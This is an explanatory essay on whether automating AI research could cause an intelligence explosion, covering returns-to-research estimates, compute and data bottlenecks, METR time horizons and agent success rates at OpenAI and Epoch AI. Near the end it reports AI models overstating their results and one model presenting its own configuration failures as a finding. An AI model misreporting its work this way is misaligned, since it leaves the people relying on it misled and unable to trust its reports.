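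An even bigger difficulty is that the numbers of researchers and chips grew at the same time. In Greenblatt's rough accounting, algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while useful labour grew 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If hardware caused most of the improvement, extra AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would achieve much less than the historical r suggests. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for fixed compute divides r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got different results from two versions of a model of how well labour can replace compute.

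Some omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates of r measure only the efficiency of the main training run and leave out gains from post-training and better tools. They also count all researchers equally, though one outstanding scientist may find what a thousand mediocre ones would miss.

### From the estimates to a verdict

Eth and Davidson make the most explicit attempt to weigh all this. They start from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4, and check it against other fields, where estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They then allow for post-training, which might double r, and for gains in capability, which might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2.

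Both the upward and the downward adjustments are judgement calls, and they are as large as the quantity being estimated, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge. They hesitated to publish even a rough probability, but they put the chance of a software-driven explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed once AI research is automated and that nobody intervenes.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, reach a similar position eighteen months later in a more urgent tone. They argue that today's efficiency gains would be enough to multiply an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They also argue that AI progress would surely slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so a much larger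 workforce should speed it up. This argument is weaker than it looks, because at a company short of chips, cutting the number of researchers tenfold could slow progress far more than a tenfold increase would speed it up.

They conclude that a path to an explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence, though compute, data, training time and tasks that remain hard to automate could each block it. They don't think the loop sustains itself yet, based on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper listed in METR's *Notes*. But they judge that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold at which it would.

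### How much room is left?

Whatever r is today, it can't stay above 1 forever. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. As software approaches that limit, further research improves it less and less, until r reaches zero.

Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human level, since humans are presumably the first species clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. AI training should therefore be able to become at least a hundred times more efficient. A hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings, fewer than the eight or nine required for Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration. But the brain's efficiency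 need not be the limit, and the first fully automated researchers will probably come from much larger training runs, with more waste to eliminate.

If r falls as the easy gains run out, the earlier automation arrives, the more likely r is to still be above 1. This counts against the argument that early automation makes a slow takeoff more likely because chips will be scarcer in the near future, though both effects could be real.

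### The loops through chips

A value of r below 1 would rule out only an explosion driven by software alone. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) distinguishes the software loop from two others. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The paper predicts that AI will automate software research first and chip production last, with the shortest delays in the software loop and the longest in chip production. If gains from the software loop alone would fade, the software and chip-technology loops together might still be enough for an explosion. If they aren't, adding the chip-production loop might be enough.

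The history of hardware is evidence that such a loop could occur. Eth and Davidson cite an r of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, well above the central estimates for software. These figures are probably too high, because they include some gains that came from factory experience and economies of scale rather than research. Much of the research money also went on equipment and experiments, which AI labour wouldn't replace.

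The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an idealized version of the chip loop in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Real chips need new machines, new factories and a lot of capital, so this loop would take much longer to start than the software one.

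### Progress comes in generations

The smooth equation reaches an infinite value at a definite date whenever λ exceeds β, which explains Solomonoff's infinity. In the example with a tenfold rise after 2.7 years, the value becomes infinite about four months later. Nobody in the field expects this to happen, but the usual reason given is only that the equation must stop applying at some point.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a more specific reason. In the smooth equation, every improvement feeds back into research instantly, but in practice a better system can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, whether a month or a minute, only a limited number of generations fit into any given period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large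 the gains are.

Growth can still be spectacular. If each generation improves software by the square of its current level, the smooth equation shoots up to infinity, while the version with fixed generations roughly doubles the number of digits in A each time. That is faster than any exponential, but it has no end date. Conversely, if generation times keep halving, even a constant gain per generation is enough to reach infinity. (Ord's paper also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β. That quantity crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β and otherwise takes different values.)

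This matters for the forecasts even though none of them predicts infinite growth. By the end of the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' forecast, software is getting twice as good about every two weeks. To keep up that pace with a new model only every three months, each model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last. Otherwise, companies would have to find much faster ways of improving their models. The fastest methods, such as having an AI rewrite the tools around itself, seem likely to stop producing gains soon unless the underlying model also improves.

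Ord's best guess is that growth will accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, settle into a faster but steady exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally plateau. If so, a few months of rising growth rates would show that the acceleration had begun but not how fast growth would be once it steadied, which is why Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times.

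### Cheaper researchers and abler ones

Another weakness of the equation is that it measures research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this logic, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

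Tadepalli therefore splits software quality in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. Each has its own r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1, because a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. If only efficiency improves, companies get more AI labour for some tasks while the rest have to wait for people to do them. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers have to cover more tasks.

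This also changes when an explosion can begin. Eth and Davidson start from full automation, but in Tadepalli's model people always keep some of the tasks. An explosion can still happen if people's share of the tasks shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the r for capability at 3.45, well above 1. The calculation uses METR's time horizons and implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. That 60% comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which may not resemble the mix of work at an AI company. The r for efficiency is much closer to 1, at 1.07, which is the ratio of efficiency growth (about 0.92 a year) to growth in research staff (about 0.86). When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and the r for efficiency was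 the lower of the two in 80%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments. It also leaves out AI with better research taste than any human, which other forecasters expect to matter a great deal. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on yearly efficiency growth, which is badly measured. Published estimates range from 0.09 to 1.17, and the lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

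An r of 1.07 would also produce an unusually slow explosion. In the simple equation, with λ at 0.9 and efficiency initially growing at 0.92 a year, the pace of progress would take about 17 years to increase tenfold.

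## What could hold automated research back?

An r above 1 makes progress accelerate only if labour is the only thing in short supply. Research also needs chips for testing ideas, people for whatever AI can't yet do, time for models to train and data for them to learn from. If any of these runs short, a company could have millions of automated researchers and get little out of most of them. Forecasters largely agree on this list but disagree about whether each shortage would prevent a fast takeoff, delay it or make it level off sooner.

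### Chips for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats three uses of chips in AI research as separate bottlenecks: running experiments, running AI researchers and training the next model. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among all three, so each extra AI researcher leaves slightly less compute for testing its ideas.

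The argument about experiments depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a team can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one without the other soon stops helping.

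The usual formula combines compute (K) and labour (L) into a single quantity of research effort. With equal weights, it is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This formula is undefined at σ = 1, where research effort is instead the square root of K × L. The table shows how much research effort grows if compute stays fixed while labour rises a hundredfold or without limit.

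| σ | Relationship | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Substitutes | About 35 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | Borderline | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | Mild complements | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | Strong complements | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | Perfect complements | No gain | No gain |

Even if compute and research labor are complements, a large speed-up is possible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.83, equivalent to a ρ of −0.2, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. The essay quotes Epoch AI's argument that if the inputs are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute runs short. How long that takes depends on how strong the complementarity is, and Epoch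 AI knew of no good estimate.

A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version argued that low values of σ fit badly with history. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of around 100 million, and the equivalent human labour by perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. Suppose that 1% more labour would raise research output as much today as 1% more compute. If σ were 0.5, 1% more labour in 2012 would have raised output at most a ten-thousandth as much as 1% more compute. Good researchers would then have been nearly useless in the years that produced much of modern deep learning, which is hard to believe. With σ at 0.83, the extra labour would have raised output between a tenth and a sixth as much as the extra compute, so this history doesn't rule out mild complementarity.

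### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect of substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58.

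They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier scale, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if their researchers could do little without these experiments. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

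The difference matters because σ determines how r should be used to judge whether an explosion is possible. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simple equation. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's weight in research before it is compared with 1. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, because compute takes roughly two-thirds of research spending and labour the remaining third. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

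Neither estimate deserves much trust. The one based on raw compute uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The one based on frontier experiments has a more basic flaw, because it assumes that the number of these experiments stays constant. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how a company divides its compute, OpenAI's for 2024, when research used a third as much as training, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. They accept that the result could be badly wrong. The ratio itself is also doubtful. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, cites research that most R&D compute goes to producing data and to internal research rather than to final training runs.

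Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many useful tests, but that number is still fixed, so the ceiling on progress in Whitfill and Wu's model remains. To avoid the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training by the same proportion.

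More analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to resolve this, and Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way forward. One could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful innovations they find, or test the same algorithms at many scales to see which gains carry over. But Ho and Whitfill admit that testing whether an innovation works at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies can afford.

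### Algorithms that need scale

Some of the best-known improvements in AI help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level. At the largest scales of 2017, when the transformer was new, they estimated its advantage at about 77 times. But later refinements to the transformer and the choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model during training) helped by about the same factor at every size they tested.

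Gains that grow with scale could hold back automated research in two ways. Small experiments understate them, so automated researchers might discard an idea that would have worked well in a large model. A 7.9-fold gain would be hard to miss, but a gain of a few per cent would be easy to miss. More importantly, a software-driven explosion happens, by definition, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. In the past, the transformer's advantage grew with each increase in the size of training runs, and analysts counted that growth as software progress. Without more chips, this source of progress ends even if research continues as before.

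Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r, which the essay concedes could very plausibly block an explosion. For example, halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives values between 0.6 and 0.95. The effect could be even larger, since counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale would lower Tadepalli's r for efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.1.

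Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes, but also that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving overall. Correcting that underestimate makes an explosion look more likely. Nobody has yet produced an estimate of r that properly accounts for both the scale dependence and the underestimate. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats whether improvements transfer from small models to large ones as a crux for a fast takeoff of the kind in *AI 2027*, and nothing published since has settled the question.

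### Tasks that still need people

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation is the basis for estimates of r, is also a leading sceptic about rapid acceleration. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe production as a set of complementary tasks, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output however cheap the others become.

Suppose AI can do unlimited work on 90% of the tasks in a research project but doesn't help with the other 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises by a factor of one divided by the remaining share, so the gain is limited to tenfold. If the people whose work AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as many people, and output rises a hundredfold. In practice this gain would probably be lower, because many good programmers would make poor research directors.

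The ceiling on research output rises steeply as the share of tasks that AI can't do shrinks. In Tadepalli's version of the formula, which lets people move to those tasks, output can't exceed its original level multiplied by (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)), where s is that share. With σ at 0.5, cutting s from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling from 100 to 400 times the original level, and cutting it to 1% raises it to 10,000 times. This is why Tadepalli's model allows an explosion even though people always keep some of the tasks.

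Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in American economic history. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private businesses would have missed out on 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated contributed little by themselves. They then simulate a future in which AI automates the discovery of ideas as well as the production of goods. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

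These dates are a poor guide to when AI research will be automated, because it is mostly digital work inside a few companies that badly want to automate it. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call heroic, and they warn that their numbers may change. Their point about the last few tasks still applies to an AI company, but the company's weak links could disappear at a very different speed.

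*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic conclusion from a related model. The model includes several fields of research, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

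The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the outcome depends on how fast automation reaches the hardest tasks, but their assumptions about that speed differ widely. Progress outside software also contributes to the explosion in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, so the result is not evidence that software research could explode by itself on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

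### Waiting for models to train

A large training run can last three months or more, so an automated company might think of its next ten improvements within a week but then have to wait months for a model that includes them.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. A company can keep improving the same model through post-training instead of starting from scratch. It can also make training more efficient. If algorithms became 16 times as efficient, for example, the company could cut a three-month run to about three weeks and still give the new model four times as much effective compute as the old one. AI has already made a small efficiency gain of this kind. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%.

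Both methods probably have limits. Post-training can improve a given base model only so far, and a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training runs can't use the same gain to train a more capable model. Ord notes that the feedback loops in AI development range from seconds, for redesigning the software tools around a model, to decades, for inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. There is no direct evidence on how much the slower loops could be shortened.

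Some research also has to happen in sequence, because one experiment's result determines what the next should be. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only as far as a project can be split into useful parts that can be worked on at the same time and then combined. The standard equation leaves this out. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much a surge of research can achieve. That limit is harder to estimate from data than r. The Epoch AI article still predicts that automated research will lead to a technological explosion, probably after a delay.

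### Data to learn from

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples of expert work. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that outperform them.

The usual reply to concerns about a data shortage is that AI can produce its own data wherever a computer can check the answer. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model can attempt a huge number of mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass and learn from them. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. But while testing a piece of code may take seconds, finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing takes experiments, which use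 compute. Producing data this way may therefore worsen a company's compute shortage.

Forethought argues that data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. It is least worried about quantity, because software progress includes getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can use one dataset in many experiments. It sees quality as a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data largely by extracting what people already know. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, it can't improve by copying them and has to construct better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer.

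New methods create another problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models reason well about the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. An AI that matches human researchers on existing methods could therefore fall behind them on methods it invents. To avoid this, it would have to write a large body of teaching material or become much better at learning from a few examples.

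According to Forethought, handicaps of this kind make each step harder by about the same proportion. If three successive steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. Doubling Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months to a tenfold speed-up gives just under three years.

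The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays constant. If good data gets harder to construct as AI moves further beyond human ability, r falls and the acceleration could fade. Whether this happens depends largely on how much past software progress came from better data. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of it, and Ho and Whitfill say such a finding could lower their odds of an explosion. Forethought replies that data in many areas has been approaching the level of the best human work for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

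Data may matter more for when AI research is automated than for how fast progress goes afterwards. AI models have plenty of code to learn from, but hardly any record of how good researchers choose their projects. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that much of what AI companies know exists only in their employees' heads. Even a model that learned very efficiently would have no data from which to learn it. Reed expects that recording this knowledge, and learning how to train on the recordings, would add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, says it can hire only a limited number of top specialists to design them.

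Tom Davidson answers in the same article that "the market economy will find a way". AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and they already employ the experts they need for AI research. But Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if skills learned in one practice environment continue to transfer poorly to others.

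### Stopping, delaying and flattening

A limit can stop an acceleration in progress only if it becomes more severe as software improves, so a handicap that lengthens every step by the same proportion can't. A shortage of experiment compute would stop the acceleration if labour and compute are complements, because research effort would then reach a ceiling while ideas kept getting harder to find.

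How soon the acceleration ends depends on the height of that ceiling. Suppose software efficiency was tripling every year before automation, and each doubling of efficiency cuts the pace of progress by about a third (a β of 0.6). If the ceiling is 30, as in Forethought's thirtyfold case, and automation raises the pace to it immediately, progress would return to its earlier pace after about a year and a half. In this short but very fast takeoff, software would become roughly 290 times as efficient, a gain that would otherwise have taken five years. With a ceiling of 2, the acceleration would save less than four months and be hard to notice.

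Scale-dependent algorithms could also stop a software-driven explosion by pushing r below 1 while the stock of chips is fixed. But companies will keep buying chips. Ho and Whitfill point out that if research requires experiment compute, research effort eventually grows at the same rate as that compute. Progress would then depend on how fast companies can build data centres, and takeoff would probably take years rather than months unless AI also sped up chip production.

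Tasks that need people would stop an explosion only if AI made too little progress on them, and a lack of data would probably mainly delay it. A minimum training time would eventually flatten the curve, as Ord expects.

Compute is therefore the limit most worth measuring. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu had to guess much of this breakdown from one published ratio.

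## How long a research task can AI complete?

How soon these limits start to matter depends on when AI can do most of the research itself. The most widely used evidence is METR's time horizon, which measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure published by Transformer, reports that the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". By this measure, the best models can often complete tasks that take a skilled person two working days or more. Yet at OpenAI, agents working without help fail at about half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

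### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR assembled about 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, then timed skilled people as they did them. AI agents attempted the same tasks, and software scored the results. For each AI, METR fitted a logistic curve, which shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer for people:

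success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, H is the AI's 50% time horizon and k determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and k is 1, the AI succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. In general, the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/k), so a flatter curve (a smaller k) means a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

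Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI can keep working. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that all of METR's tasks were ones that software could score, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. An AI with a four-hour horizon may therefore do much worse on four-hour tasks that are harder to score.

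### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They thought growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's next version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and showed a clear speed-up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and three months for the 2025 models alone. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with David Rein of METR.

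If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold a year; if it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, it would reach a month of human work in just under four years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one. Forecast dates based on the horizon therefore depend on which rate the forecaster assumes.

The forum post argues that the faster rate will probably be temporary. It says companies were rapidly increasing their spending on compute for reinforcement learning, and can't keep doing so once it makes up a large part of their total spending. Some readers also noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to rise together, had begun to diverge. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon jumped, but its 80% horizon was roughly on the existing trend. One reader reported that some METR staff suspected measurement noise in the recent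 50% estimates.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AIs' results on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between two minutes and thirty minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier progress was probably less impressive than it looked. This does not apply to the growth from o3 to Opus 4.5, which took place entirely above thirty minutes.

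### When models outgrow the tasks

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 16 hours or more, with a very wide interval. METR had too few hard tasks to give much more than a lower bound. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Suppose a test's longest tasks are fifteen that each take people eight hours, and k is 1. An AI with a 16-hour horizon should solve ten of them, and an AI with a 32-hour horizon should solve twelve. Two lucky successes could therefore double an estimate of 16 hours, and two faulty tasks that no AI could pass could halve an estimate of 32 hours. Each further doubling of the horizon adds fewer solved tasks, so eventually the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

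Faulty tasks limit other benchmarks too. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes the test as effectively saturated, meaning it has little room left to measure improvement. It compares this with ImageNet, a standard set of test images, in which about 6% of labels are wrong or ambiguous.

METR can restore the measure by adding longer tasks, but this is slow and expensive. A forty-hour task takes a skilled person a week to do once, and METR needs many such tasks. Software must also be able to score them, which is harder to arrange for a week of research than for an hour of debugging. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By November, METR had published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are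 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Some analysts now estimate a model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One such estimate puts the 80% horizon of frontier models at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is longer than almost any task behind METR's original estimates, so the figure is an extrapolation that no direct test supports.

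### What agents finish inside OpenAI

AI companies can study how often agents succeed at the work researchers actually give them, which is closer to the real question. OpenAI published such figures in September 2026 in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* and updated them in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

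The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table. The last two rows are rough estimates, made by fitting METR's curve to those rates, with each range of task lengths represented by its midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
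|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend. The implied 80% horizon barely moved, because success rates improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 80% values are much less certain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

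Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. This gap is much larger than the gap between the two length ranges, though monitoring tasks may also be shorter. A single horizon for "AI research" therefore averages over tasks with very different success rates.

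OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Separate evidence suggests that delegation is changing fast. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

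In September OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, working "under human direction". The claim is easier to reconcile with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours because of that human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of that length had involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

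### Open-ended research

Most of these tasks have a clear goal that somebody else has chosen. To fully automate research, AI would also need to answer questions for which nobody knows the right approach. Researchers tried to measure this ability directly in several tests in 2026, and agents did much worse than expected from their time horizons.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave frontier agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the graders knew the subject far better than a conference reviewer would. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on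 either question, and the graders rejected both results.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Many good human teams would also get nowhere in six days on a question that somebody else had chosen. But the agents don't seem to have failed simply because their time horizons were too short. They sustained days of engineering and still failed at the research, so a benchmark of longer engineering tasks wouldn't have predicted the result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a plain-language post on the study, similarly criticizes the benchmarks behind recent speculation that recursive self-improvement is close, because they cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

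In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was not new to them, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent such methods.

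This test had a numerical target, which removes some of the doubt about biased graders. But it covers only one invention, and a method that humans have just found may be unusually hard to match, since researchers publish their successes and not the many ideas that failed. As evidence in the other direction, OpenAI staff credited Codex with helping to generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). In the same interviews, staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and some complained about agents' research judgement. "Helping" could mean many things, but it suggests that people and agents working together can find things that agents working alone do not.

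Epoch AI also graded models on its own everyday work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, averaging 65%. If an employee had submitted their outputs, Epoch AI would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision.

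Such scores don't mean that the work is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The agent had completed most of the steps correctly, but its report would have misled anyone who relied on it.

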